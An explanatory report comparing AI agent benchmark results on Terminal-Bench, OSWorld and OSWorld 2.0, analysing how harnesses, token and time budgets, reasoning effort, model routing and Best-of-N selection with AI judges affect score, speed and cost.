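GPT-5.4 scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and 54.8% in Terminus 2. That gap is larger than the gap between many pairs of models.

Most of Codex's advantage came from speed. Over half of all failed runs on version 2.1 had run out of time, and the share varied from 18% in Google's harness to 68% in Anthropic's. When Buchanan and colleagues reran some agents with up to 32 times the original time limit, Codex's lead of about 20 points with GPT-5.4 mostly disappeared, and its 30-point lead with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini shrank to 5. Its advantage with these models might therefore matter little to a user who can leave an agent running overnight.

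Other models depend less on the harness. On the official leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scored about five points lower in Terminus 2 than in its company's own harness, and Fable 5 scored under three points lower. A company's own harness is not always better, though. Gemini 3 Pro scored 74.4% in Terminus 2 and 66.3% in Google's harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored five points higher in Terminus 2 than in Anthropic's Claude Code on version 2.0 of the benchmark, but six points lower on version 2.1.

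### Which humans?

Terminal-Bench's release announcements and leaderboards compare agents with one another and give no human pass rate. The reference solutions show that the tasks are possible, but not how long a person would take or how many people would fail. So unlike an OSWorld score, a Terminal-Bench score of 65% can't be compared with a human score.

Specialists are a better comparison than average computer users, who would presumably score close to zero. An agent could beat those users by solving one task in ten, but that wouldn't show it was useful. The tasks are too varied for any one specialist, though. Version 3.0 covers seven domains. If each had the same number of tasks, a specialist who could solve 90% of the tasks in their own domain and 10% of the others would score 21%. Seven such specialists, one per domain, would score 90% if each did only the tasks in their own domain.

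An agent that scored 65% would beat each of these people but fall far short of the team. The comparison with individuals matters more to a small firm whose one technician handles everything, while a company with a department for each kind of work has more reason to look at the team's score. At that company the agent would still perform worse than the staff, though perhaps at a much lower cost.

Expert time estimates, which some other benchmarks use, would fill only part of the gap, because they indicate how much work a task takes but not how often experts get it wrong. The tasks may also differ from specialists' daily work. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that high scores on such benchmarks may not reflect competence at routine terminal work.

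### What a doubling of the budget buys

Success often rises with the logarithm of the budget, at least over some range. In such a log-linear relation, every doubling adds the same number of percentage points:

**success at budget *B* = success at budget *B*₀ + *g* × log₂(*B*/*B*₀)**

Here *B*₀ is the starting budget and *g* is the gain per doubling. For example, a hypothetical agent succeeds 30% of the time with one million tokens and gains six percentage points with each doubling. The example assumes that the agent always uses its whole budget and that tokens cost $2 per million, close to the average for GPT-6 Astra's run on version 4.0.

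| Tokens per attempt | Success | Cost per attempt | Cost of each additional success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | $2 | |
| 2 million | 36% | $4 | $33 |
| 4 million | 42% | $8 | $67 |
| 8 million | 48% | $16 | $133 |
| 16 million | 54% | $32 | $267 |

Over 100 attempts, going from one million tokens to two adds $200 to the bill and six successes, or $33 for each. Going from eight million to sixteen also adds six successes, but for $1,600, or $267 each. The line on the chart stays straight because each doubling of tokens adds the same number of successes, even though the price of each additional success doubles. The last doubling is worth buying only if a finished task is worth more than $267. Real agents stop when they think they are done, so their bills would usually rise more slowly than this.

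For individual tasks, by contrast, *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, which covers 107 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run, approximates success with an S-shaped curve. The agent almost always fails below a certain budget, and its chance of success then rises over a fairly narrow range of budgets. One long run can therefore succeed where several short ones, each stopped below that range, would all fail.

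The average score can still rise in a straight line with each doubling of the budget if the tasks become solvable at very different budgets. For example, if six more tasks in a hundred become solvable at each doubling, the average rises by six points. The line flattens once the budget exceeds what the agent needs for the hardest task it can do, because the remaining failures have some other cause.

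When Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by as much as 32 times, coverage rose and then levelled off. Coverage is an estimate of the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, so it is more generous than the success rate of a single attempt. GLM 5.1 reached high coverage on a small budget, while GPT-5.4 used many more tokens to get there. Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 31B, both smaller open models, levelled off lower. By then, few runs except those of the Qwen models were still hitting the time limit, so more time alone would probably have helped with few of the remaining tasks.

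On OSWorld, the gain from doubling the step budget also varied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained about 8.8 points per doubling between 15 and 50 steps but only 4.8 between 50 and 100.

### Token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has studied budgets most closely in cybersecurity. Some of its tests use a cyber range, a simulated network in which the agent must complete a long series of steps in order. AISI notes that its ranges lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected network, and don't penalise an agent for setting off alerts.

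On a 32-step range that simulates a company network, AISI gave agents up to 100 million tokens per run and recorded how many steps they had completed at each level of token use. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of its 10 runs, and completed 22 steps on average. Its other seven runs averaged fewer than 18 steps, a little over half the total. AISI reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps. GPT-5.5 later became the second model to finish, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

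There is less evidence for older models at the largest budgets. For each of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 Codex, AISI did 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five up to 100 million. Five runs are too few to tell whether performance has levelled off or is still rising slowly.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, AISI's McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues varied the budget for up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine as well as cybersecurity. Larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25 percent, with the clearest gains in cybersecurity and software, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*. Newer models gained more than older ones, and agents used more tokens on tasks that would take an expert longer.

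If newer models gain more from a large budget, a low token limit understates their lead and makes progress look slower than it is. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks agents could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that this estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. That limit is a fortieth of the largest budget on the 32-step range.

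Gains on the 107-task set had apparently not leveled off by 50 million tokens, since *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* concludes that evaluators will have to keep raising budgets. It also found that one-million-token runs can distinguish one generation of models from the next but are a poor guide to which new tasks a new model will solve. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, sensibly argues that a plain score is enough where extra spending hardly changes it, but that a measure must account for spending where the returns are high. Terminal-Bench 2.1 with generous time limits is close to the first case, and long cyber tasks are evidently in the second.

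## cua-speedrun: time and cost per task at each reasoning setting

Extra computation makes the user wait longer as well as pay more. An agent that takes 15 minutes to change a setting is of little use to someone waiting at the screen, even if it scores well. In 2025 the leading agents were often that slow. Some agents now finish a typical OSWorld task faster than the students did.

### Where the time went in 2025

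*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2026; first posted June 2025) timed two leading open-source agents on 39 OSWorld tasks. It gives the example of an agent that took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs, which should take a person with basic skills less than 30 seconds.

The agents spent most of their time on calls to large models. Agent S2 used a model to plan each step and reflect on the result, and these calls took 87% of its time on average. GTA1 requested four candidate plans at every step and had a model judge them, and these calls took 97% of its time. Taking screenshots and carrying out actions took 3% for S2 and 1% for GTA1. Late steps could take three times as long as early ones, as the history grew.

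Both agents also wasted steps. GTA1 used all 100 of its steps trying to make Bing the default search engine, and spent 72 of them in loops. In the worst loop, the planning model correctly asked for the list of search engines, but the smaller model that chooses where to click kept choosing points near the tab bar. That loop lasted 27 minutes and cost $8.47. (Abhyankar and colleagues put GTA1's average cost at $2.43 per task, but the token bill they give for all 39 tasks comes to about $307, or nearly $8 each.)

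Two computer science graduate students worked out a short sequence of actions for each of the 369 tasks and checked it on the virtual machine, to find out how many steps the tasks need. They counted each action as one step, then counted again with all the actions a person could choose from a single screenshot grouped into one step. The average spreadsheet task needs 13.2 steps by the first count and 4.5 by the second.

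Abhyankar and colleagues conclude that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These ratios come from a score that weights each success by its efficiency and also penalises steps spent on failures:

**weighted score = average of (success × human steps ÷ agent steps) × (1 − average steps in failed runs ÷ step budget)**

Here success is 1 or 0. The best agent completed 41.4% of tasks, and its weighted score was 15.6% against the single actions and 9.6% against the groups. Dividing 41.4 by each of these scores gives the two ratios, which probably overstate how many extra steps the successful runs took. If failed runs used half the budget on average, the penalty alone would halve the score, and the successful runs would have needed only about a third more steps than the single-action routes. Those routes are also close to the shortest possible, and most people would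 take a few unnecessary steps.

### One clock for every agent

Times from different studies are hard to compare because the machines and harnesses differ. Aggarwal and colleagues' cua-speedrun, released in September 2026, therefore ran every agent on identical virtual machines from one cloud provider. It timed each agent from when it received its instruction until it finished or hit a limit, excluding setup and grading. It tested 56 configurations on OSWorld and 21 on OSWorld 2.0, where a configuration is a model with a particular harness and reasoning setting.

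cua-speedrun used 50 tasks from OSWorld and 52 from OSWorld 2.0, because running every configuration on every task would have been expensive. It dropped 74 of OSWorld's 369 tasks because they involved live websites or reviewers disagreed on them. From the remaining 295, a program then picked the 50 whose pattern of scores across nine agents best matched the pattern on all 295.

As a check, they repeated the selection nine times, each time leaving out one agent and predicting that agent's full score from the smaller set. The predictions were off by 2.2 points on average, which is probably a little lucky, since sets of 49 and 51 tasks gave errors of more than four points. The predicted times were off by 31 seconds on average, so gaps of a few seconds between fast agents mean little.

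The cua-speedrun scores aren't directly comparable to the students' 72.36%. The students attempted all 369 tasks in their original form, and their score on these 50 is unknown. On a random 50 of the 369, they could easily have scored anywhere from 61% to 84%, and these 50 weren't chosen at random. The cua-speedrun scores also include partial credit. For example, GPT-6 Astra at low effort scored 90.8% but fully completed 87.2% of the tasks. It would probably beat the students on the same 50 tasks, but the margin is unknown.

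Each of the 50 tasks is worth two percentage points, so the many configurations that scored 91.6%, 89.6% or 87.6% are at most two tasks apart. Most configurations had a single run. Astra at low effort had five, of which four scored 91.6% and one 87.6%.

### Ninety seconds on OSWorld

The table shows some of the OSWorld results, with average time and model cost per task.

| Configuration | Score | Time | Cost |
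|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 61.8% | 74 s | $0.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 81.6% | 161 s | $0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 87.6% | 86 s | $0.39 |
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, xhigh | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 91.6% | 136 s | $0.66 |
| Kimi K3, max | 89.6% | 444 s | $0.50 |

A Pareto frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on one measure without being worse on another. For score and cost, the OSWorld frontier ends at Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reached the top score for 11 cents per task. Spending more than that could only buy speed. Astra at low effort was 38 seconds faster per task than Gemini and cost 42 cents more, or about $40 per hour of waiting avoided. Paying that much is reasonable when a busy person is waiting at the screen, but not when the job runs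 overnight.

The students' median time was 112 seconds, so Astra at low effort was somewhat faster and Gemini slightly slower. Both agents also cost less per task than the students' time, which would cost 93 cents at $30 an hour. The time comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because their times are averages, which a few long tasks pull up, while the students' time is a median. The students had some very long tasks too, so their average must have been well above 112 seconds.

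Fast agents save time mostly by generating fewer tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash generated 5.6 times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort and took 2.7 times as long. Kimi K3 at max effort matched the score of Astra at high effort but generated over six times as many tokens and took 4.4 times as long.

### Fifteen minutes on OSWorld 2.0

On the longer tasks, Astra at high effort scored 75.0%, took 914 seconds (about 15 minutes) and cost $7.39. No other model in the test was on the frontier for score and time. Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort cost much less, $2.91, but scored 59.9% and took 34 minutes. Kimi K3, which had performed about as well as Astra on OSWorld, scored only 28.5% and took 80 minutes.

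The median human time in *OSWorld 2.0* is about 1.6 hours, so Astra took roughly a sixth as long as a person. But the human time is a rough estimate for finishing a job, and Astra left many jobs unfinished; its 75.0% score includes partial credit. Aggarwal and colleagues report that Astra got full credit on the same 13 of the 52 jobs at all four effort levels they tried, so its strict completion rate was at least 25% at each level. When a job is left unfinished, someone has to find what is missing and fix it, which could easily take longer than the agent's 15 minutes.

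The test setup may partly explain some models' low scores on these jobs. Muse Spark 1.3 scored between 31% and 34% depending on effort, although Meta had reported a partial score of 66.9% for it on the August release. MiniMax M3 scored 4.1% at best, compared with 22.3% in XLANG Lab's June test. The smaller task set could explain some of the difference, but probably not a drop of half or more. So the finding that no open-weight model reached either frontier is less reliable for OSWorld 2.0 than for the original test.

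### Why OpenAI's figure is 40 minutes

OpenAI's estimate for Astra on these jobs is much longer, at roughly 40 minutes each. Aggarwal and colleagues measured their 15 minutes with a clock, but OpenAI's figure comes from unexplained "latency simulations", so any explanation of the gap is partly guesswork.

The choice of tasks is unlikely to be the main reason, because both tests used tasks that work offline. If OpenAI's offline set is the same 63 tasks from which cua-speedrun took its 52, the other 11 would have to average more than two and a half hours each to bring the overall average up to 40 minutes.

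Reasoning effort may account for some of the gap. OpenAI reports the best score it got at any effort level, and Astra took 21 minutes in cua-speedrun at xhigh, the highest level tested there. OpenAI also offers a max level, which is presumably slower.

The rest probably comes from the number of steps, the time each one takes, or both. At high effort in cua-speedrun, Astra ran in Codex and took about 51 steps per job, at 18 seconds per step. That many steps would have to take 47 seconds each to fill 40 minutes. OpenAI's runs may have put fewer actions in each step, or its simulation may have assumed slower responses. OpenAI also sped up Codex for computer use when it launched Astra, and the simulation may not include that change.

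For planning purposes, 15 minutes is what one well-tuned setup achieved and 40 is a more cautious figure. Both are well below 1.6 hours.

### When more thinking pays

Extra reasoning can make an agent faster. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an older model, scored 33.6% on OSWorld at low effort and 57.6% at medium, while its average time per task fell from 492 seconds to 268. It wrote more than twice as many tokens at medium effort, but it wasted fewer steps on actions such as trying to enter spreadsheet text through key combinations. Because it took far fewer steps, its cost per task fell from $1.40 to $0.59. High effort added only two more points, equivalent to one task, and took 69 seconds longer.

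Newer models rarely get stuck like this on short tasks, and the benefit of extra thinking then depends on the work.

| Model and effort | OSWorld score | Time | Cost | OSWorld 2.0 score | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.11 | 35.3% | 23 min | $1.88 |
| medium | 91.6% | 250 s | $0.22 | 59.9% | 34 min | $2.91 |
| high | 87.6% | 348 s | $0.35 | 60.2% | 51 min | $5.02 |
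| GPT-6 Astra, low | 90.8% | 90 s | $0.53 | 68.2% | 15 min | $6.34 |
| medium | 89.6% | 90 s | $0.60 | 67.2% | 14 min | $6.52 |
| high | 89.6% | 101 s | $0.64 | 75.0% | 15 min | $7.39 |
| xhigh | 91.6% | 127 s | $0.71 | 76.9% | 21 min | $8.18 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, minimal | 61.6% | 264 s | $0.08 | 34.0% | 25 min | $0.39 |
| xhigh | 77.6% | 612 s | $0.16 | 32.2% | 38 min | $0.64 |

Raising Gemini 3.8 Flash to medium effort doubled its time and cost on OSWorld without improving its score. On OSWorld 2.0, the same change added almost 25 points for about a dollar more per task. High effort cost another $2.10 per task and added less than half a point. For Astra, the useful increase was from medium to high effort, which added eight points and took 10% more time.

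Muse Spark gained 16 points from extra thinking on OSWorld but none on the harder OSWorld 2.0. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest roughly the opposite pattern, in which extra thinking helps with hard tasks but not easy ones. A more likely rule is that it helps with tasks just beyond what the model can do at its current setting. Gemini had already completed nearly all the OSWorld tasks it was ever going to complete, and Muse Spark's failures on the long OSWorld 2.0 tasks may have had another cause, perhaps the harness.

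The jobs that a model completes at every setting support this. On five such OSWorld 2.0 jobs, Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 22 minutes at low effort and 50 at high. On 13 such jobs, Astra averaged 13 minutes at medium effort and 19 at xhigh. The extra thinking wasn't needed to complete these jobs, so all of its benefit must come from other jobs. A user who could tell in advance which jobs need more thinking would save a lot of time, but difficulty is hard to judge from an instruction.

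Extra attempts would also have helped Astra little on the short tasks. In five runs at low effort, it got full credit on the same 42 tasks every time and never got full credit on another six. Averaged over the tasks, its chance of getting full credit was 87.2% with a single attempt and 88.0% with five.

Earlier evidence from outside the desktop is less encouraging about higher reasoning effort. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* tests 2025 models on web, coding, science and customer-service tasks, and compares lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. Because those 21 include ties, the abstract overstates the result when it reports that more effort reduced accuracy in most runs. Even if effort made no difference, accuracy would fall in about half of the comparisons by chance. The result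 is reasonable evidence that extra reasoning often failed to help these models, but it doesn't show well that the extra reasoning hurt them. The high setting for the Claude models was also only 4,096 reasoning tokens.

The same leaderboard gives little reason to buy the most expensive model. The most expensive model tested was on the frontier for accuracy and cost in only one of the nine benchmarks, while the very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it in seven. This is partly because the cheapest model is almost automatically on the frontier.

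### Batching and harnesses

Astra was faster when it batched several actions between screenshots. At xhigh effort, it averaged 7.1 steps and 127 seconds per OSWorld task. When Aggarwal and colleagues forced it to take a new screenshot after every action, it scored the same but needed 16.5 steps and 183 seconds.

The largest savings come from finding a shorter method. One OSWorld task is to clean up a column of movie titles. In one run, Astra entered formulas row by row, which took seven steps and 97 seconds. In another, it selected the whole column and entered one formula for all the rows, finishing in two steps and 40 seconds. Both runs got full credit.

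For Kimi K3, batching cut the average time from 606 to 444 seconds at max effort but raised it from 305 to 358 seconds at high effort. This was a weak test of batching because Kimi's "single" setting already let it put several actions in one block of code, and the number of steps hardly changed.

The effect of the harness also depended on effort. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 75.6% in Codex and 61.8% in a simpler harness that calls the model directly. At medium effort, the simpler harness also reached 75.6%, taking 119 seconds and costing 1.9 cents per task, compared with 145 seconds and 2.5 cents for Codex at low effort. At high effort, the simpler harness beat Codex by two points in half the time. A buyer who compares harnesses at only one effort level could therefore choose the wrong one.

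The choice of harness can also greatly affect cost. On Online Mind2Web, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* lists $171 for a full run of GPT-5 in the SeeAct harness and $1,577 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser-Use, although their scores differ by only two points. The ninefold gap shouldn't be attributed to the harness alone, because the models also differed and the double counting in the leaderboard's costs may have affected the two runs unequally.

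Some harnesses had bugs. Aggarwal and colleagues built a test program that compares the action a model requests with the input the desktop receives. One harness for Gemini turned a request to scroll down five clicks into scrolling up by 600. A harness for Qwen released the Ctrl key before clicking, and common tools for controlling the desktop typed ">" when the agent asked for "<". Aggarwal and colleagues fixed these faults for cua-speedrun, but other benchmarks may well have recorded similar faults as mistakes by the model.

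### Why faster screenshots slowed Astra down

OSWorld's standard software pauses for two seconds after every action before it takes a screenshot. With the other delays, an agent waits about 2.5 to 2.8 seconds to see the result of a click or keystroke. Aggarwal and colleagues built a faster version that returns the screenshot in under 30 milliseconds, then ran Astra at low effort five times with each version.

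The fast version cut the computer's own processing time from 12.7 seconds per task to 0.3, but the average task time rose from 90 seconds to 99. The screenshots now often arrived before the program had finished responding. In one run, Astra opened the Save As dialog, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and asked for another. By the time the second one arrived, 5.8 seconds had passed. Extra screenshots like this raised the average number of steps per task from 5.9 to 8.2, and the cost per task rose from $0.53 to $0.91.

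A pause of a tenth of a second would have been enough for the dialog to appear. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that current models don't use such short waits well because their training didn't include desktops that respond at different speeds. A harness could presumably add the pause itself. But even a perfect fix would save only about 12 of Astra's 90 seconds, because the model and its harness still take about 85% of the time. In the 2025 agents, calls to large models took 87% or more.

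### Calling a stronger model only when needed

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* draws its frontiers assuming that a user can mix two agents by sending a random share of the tasks to each. Switching models within a task can do better than this random mix if the switches are well timed.

Wei, Ni and colleagues tested such a system in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (April 2026). A small, cheap model starts each task, and two even smaller classifiers read its recent reasoning and actions after every step. The first looks for signs that the agent is stuck, such as repeated clicks, and if it finds any, it hands control to a large model. The second looks for milestones, points where the agent seems to have completed a meaningful part of the task. At each milestone, a large model compares the latest screenshots with the user's instruction and takes over if the agent has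 drifted off course. This second check matters because a small model can open the wrong page and then continue sensibly from there.

| Models on OSWorld | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B (small) alone | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Kimi K2.5 (large) alone | 60.1% | $0.132 |
| EvoCUA-8B with Kimi K2.5 | 58.2% | $0.051 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (large) alone | 58.1% | $0.881 |
| EvoCUA-8B with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55.4% | $0.224 |

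Routing cut the cost by 61% with Kimi and 75% with Claude, and lowered the success rate by two or three points. Spending the same 5.1 cents on a random mix of EvoCUA and Kimi would give a success rate of only about 48%, so the classifiers were picking useful moments to switch. The large model took over in about half of the tasks. With Kimi, the average response time fell by 46%, from 8.3 to 4.5 seconds, but the routed agent needed about three more steps per task, so the time saved over a whole task was about 39%.

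The system worked this well even though its milestone classifier was rather inaccurate. On held-out data, the classifier found 65% of the milestones that a larger model had labelled, and about 40% of its alarms were false. False alarms do little harm, since each one only leads to an unnecessary check. A simpler system that ran the same check at fixed intervals did somewhat worse, with 55.1% success at 7 cents per task.

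Cheaper models have since overtaken these pairings. In cua-speedrun, GPT-5.6 Luna at high effort scored 81.6% for 3 cents a task, without routing. The two tests used different task sets and scoring, but that can't explain a gap of more than 20 points. Routing would therefore save little money on short tasks. It might still be worthwhile on jobs like those in OSWorld 2.0, where the best agent cost over $7 per attempt and the cheaper ones scored much lower.

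## Behavior Best-of-N: several attempts, one chosen

Best-of-N spends more money to make several complete attempts at a task, whereas routing saves money by using a strong model for only part of it. Agent S3 got its 72.6% on OSWorld using Best-of-N, with ten attempts at each task.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Agents for Computer Use*, introduced the method behind that result, Behavior Best-of-N. They work at Simular, the company that makes Agent S3. (A later revision of the paper renames the method Behavior Judge.)

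### From ten runs to one

Agent S3 can click and type, or hand part of the task to a coding agent that writes and runs programs. Behavior Best-of-N then works as follows:

1. The system starts N copies of the same virtual machine, and an agent attempts the task in each. The runs differ because the model's output is partly random.
2. For every action, a model compares the screenshot before it with one taken three seconds after, and writes down what changed. For a click, the model also gets a marker showing where the pointer was and an enlarged view of that spot.
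3. These notes, with the first and last screenshots, make up a "behavior narrative" of the run.
4. A judge model reads all N narratives together and answers a multiple-choice question about which run did the task best, citing the notes as evidence.
5. The system submits the chosen run and ignores the rest.

Ten attempts may produce hundreds of screenshots, and the narratives leave out most of what these show. They also describe what an action did rather than what the agent thought it did. If a click misses the Save button, the agent may continue as though it had saved the file, but the narrative should show that nothing changed.

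### Results

| Agent S3 with | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OSWorld, 100 steps | 62.6% | 69.9% (N = 10) |
| GPT-5 | OSWorld, 50 steps | 61.1% | 63.5% (N = 10) |
| GPT-5 Mini | OSWorld, 100 steps | 49.8% | 60.2% (N = 10) |
| GPT-5 | WindowsAgentArena, 100 steps | 50.2% | 56.6% (N = 3) |
| GPT-5 | AndroidWorld | 68.1% | 71.6% (N = 3) |

The gains on Windows and Android suggest that the method isn't specific to OSWorld's Linux desktop, although the Android gain is only four of 116 tasks. Improving the agent itself helped more than choosing among several attempts. With GPT-5 and a single attempt per task, Agent S3 scored 13.8 points higher than its predecessor, Agent S2, and took 62% less time.

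The 72.6% result came in December 2025 from a mix of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 runs. Simular (2025) announced it as a breakthrough in operating computers "with human-like reliability", though the system needed ten tries at each task.

Most of the benefit came from the first few extra attempts. GPT-5 scored 64.7% with two attempts, 66.1% with three, 68.0% with four, 66.9% with five and 69.9% with ten. The dip at five is probably noise. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried a knockout tournament, in which the judge compares two runs at a time. With two runs, the two methods are essentially the same procedure, yet the tournament scored 62.8% and the multiple-choice question 64.7%.

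### The mathematics

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then:

**chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N***

For *p* = 0.6 and *N* = 5, this is 1 − 0.4^5, or 99.0%. A user gets that success rate only if the judge always picks a successful run when there is one.

The judge can't affect the result when all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. It matters when some succeed and others fail. If *q* is the chance that it picks a good run from such a mixed set, then:

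**chance that the submitted run is good = *p*^*N* + *q* × (1 − *p*^*N* − (1 − *p*)^*N*)**

In the example, all five attempts succeed in 7.8% of sets, all five fail in 1.0%, and the other 91.2% contain both successes and failures. A perfect judge would give a success rate of 99.0%. A judge that picks a successful attempt in 78.4% of the mixed sets, the rate measured for Agent S3, would give 79.3%.

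Failures are also correlated, because some tasks are too hard for the agent on every attempt. Suppose it always completes 30% of tasks, never completes 20%, and has a 60% chance on each attempt at the remaining half. Its average is still 60%, but five attempts now help with only half the tasks.

| Five attempts, 60% average success | Perfect judge | Judge right on 78.4% of mixed sets |
|---|---|---|
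| Independent attempts | 99.0% | 79.3% |
| Some tasks always or never succeed | 79.5% | 69.6% |

The simple formula promises a gain of 39 points, and the more realistic version delivers less than ten.

Agent S3's results look much like the bottom row. On 159 of 361 OSWorld tasks, some of its ten GPT-5 runs succeeded and others failed. The judge chose a successful run on 78.4% of these mixed tasks, and the total score was 69.9%, so a perfect judge would have scored about 79.5%. Random choice would have succeeded on about 62% of the mixed tasks, so the judge achieved a little over two fifths of the possible improvement over chance.

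Estimating the chance of at least one success also takes some care. *MolmoWeb* (2026), which tests small web agents, uses a standard estimator. If *c* of *m* recorded runs succeeded, the chance that *k* of them include a success is:

**1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)**

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With two successes in five runs, a random pair includes at least one success 70% of the time. On this measure, four attempts raised the agents' success rate by more than 20 points on the web test WebVoyager. An AI judge decided which runs had succeeded, so its mistakes may have inflated the gain.

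### How the judge goes wrong

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues inspected 35 mixed tasks on which the judge had chosen badly according to OSWorld's scripts. They decided that most of the choices were acceptable, which raised the judge's accuracy on mixed tasks to 92.8% and the overall score to 76.3%. But they reviewed only the apparent mistakes, so the correction could only raise the scores. The 76.3% isn't comparable with the students' 72.36%, since nobody regraded the students' failures in the same way.

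Of the 12 mistakes that remained, eight came from errors in the narratives. In one, the agent was supposed to make a photo's colours more vibrant but set vibrancy to −17, and the narrative left out the minus sign. The other four involved the coding agent. On a task to hide spreadsheet rows containing "N/A", the agent in one run hid them with code, checked the result and stopped. In another run, it did not notice that the code had worked and tried again with the mouse. The judge chose the second run, apparently because its narrative was more detailed.

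The form in which the judge receives each run also affects the score. With ten GPT-5 Mini runs per task, the judge scored 60.2% using behavior narratives, 56.8% using captions of individual screenshots, 56.0% using screenshots alone and 55.0% using short summaries. The screenshot judge was at a disadvantage because it received only about five images from each run. All four versions beat the 49.8% average of a single run.

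Scoring each run separately worked much worse than comparing the runs with each other. The researchers adapted WebJudge to rate each run from 1 to 5 and submitted the highest-rated one, breaking ties at random. This method barely beat the average run, and its score fell as N approached ten. Comparing the runs can reveal that one changed the wrong column, even if each looks plausible by itself.

More attempts can also make a weak judge's choices worse. *SkillTV-Bench* (2026) simulated this kind of selection on 14 agent tasks. The best judge raised success by 22.6 points, to 45.5%, when choosing among ten runs. Two other methods peaked at five runs, and selection by GPT-5.2 ended up slightly less successful than a single run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that judge errors start to dominate beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples, which looks optimistic for agents.

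### Better judges in 2026

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as judges on 1,019 computer-use runs that people had labelled. Claude Opus 4.8 was the most accurate, at 89.7%. On 284 harder runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, which is what a judge would have scored by rejecting every run. The published rates imply that it accepted about 120 of the harder runs, of which about half were good.

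In two thirds of their errors, the judges accepted unfinished work. They relied heavily on the agent's own account of what it did. Removing the text of its thoughts and actions changed 22.7% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw barely affected their accuracy. These results support Simular's decision to build narratives from changes on the screen, though comparing ten runs is a somewhat different task from grading one.

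Adding judges didn't solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. A vote among the top three scored only about one point higher than the best judge. Sun and colleagues therefore trained their own models, called OS-Shepherd, on nearly 100,000 examples in which strong judges had agreed. The larger model was 85.6% accurate on the full set and 62.7% on the hard set. It is far cheaper to run than the best judges, which cost $45 to $100 for one pass through the full set.

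In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small judge that sees only the instruction and a video made from screenshots. It was 84.7% accurate on their test, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. So a judge can be trained to judge well from the screen, even though general models seem to rely more on the text. Neither study shows how much its trained judge would improve best-of-N results on OSWorld.

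### Mixing models

Different models fail on different tasks, so attempts from a mix of models are more likely to include a success. But the judge also has more bad runs to reject. The table shows Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' results for four attempts, split evenly between the models.

| Models | At least one success | Submitted run succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 69.9% |
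| GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.1% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini | 74.1% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.5% | 68.4% |

The four-model mix was the most likely to include a successful attempt, but it scored lower than Opus alone. Pairing GPT-5 with Opus worked best, reaching 72.6% with ten attempts and coming within a point of that with four.

It can be worthwhile to use a cheap model for the attempts and a strong one as the judge. The open model Qwen3-VL-30B averaged 33.3% in single runs. Choosing among ten runs raised this to 40.9% when Qwen wrote and judged the narratives, and to 51.5% when GPT-5 did both.

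### Ten times the bill, but not ten times the wait

A single Agent S3 run with GPT-5 cost 72 cents on average. Generating narratives added 11 cents, and judging ten runs added 3 cents. Ten attempts therefore cost about $8.30 per task if the 11 cents covers one run's narrative, or $7.30 if it covers all ten.

That money raised the success rate by 7.3 points, so each additional completed task cost roughly $90 to $105. Having a person redo the failures would be much cheaper, at about a dollar for a typical task, if the user could tell which runs had failed.

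Waiting time grows more slowly because the runs happen side by side. A run took 891 seconds on average, writing narratives took 433 and judging took 226, for a total of about 26 minutes. Ten runs in a row would take two and a half hours before any judging. The actual wait is somewhat longer than 26 minutes because judging can't start until the slowest run finishes. The system could save some time by writing the narratives while the agents work.

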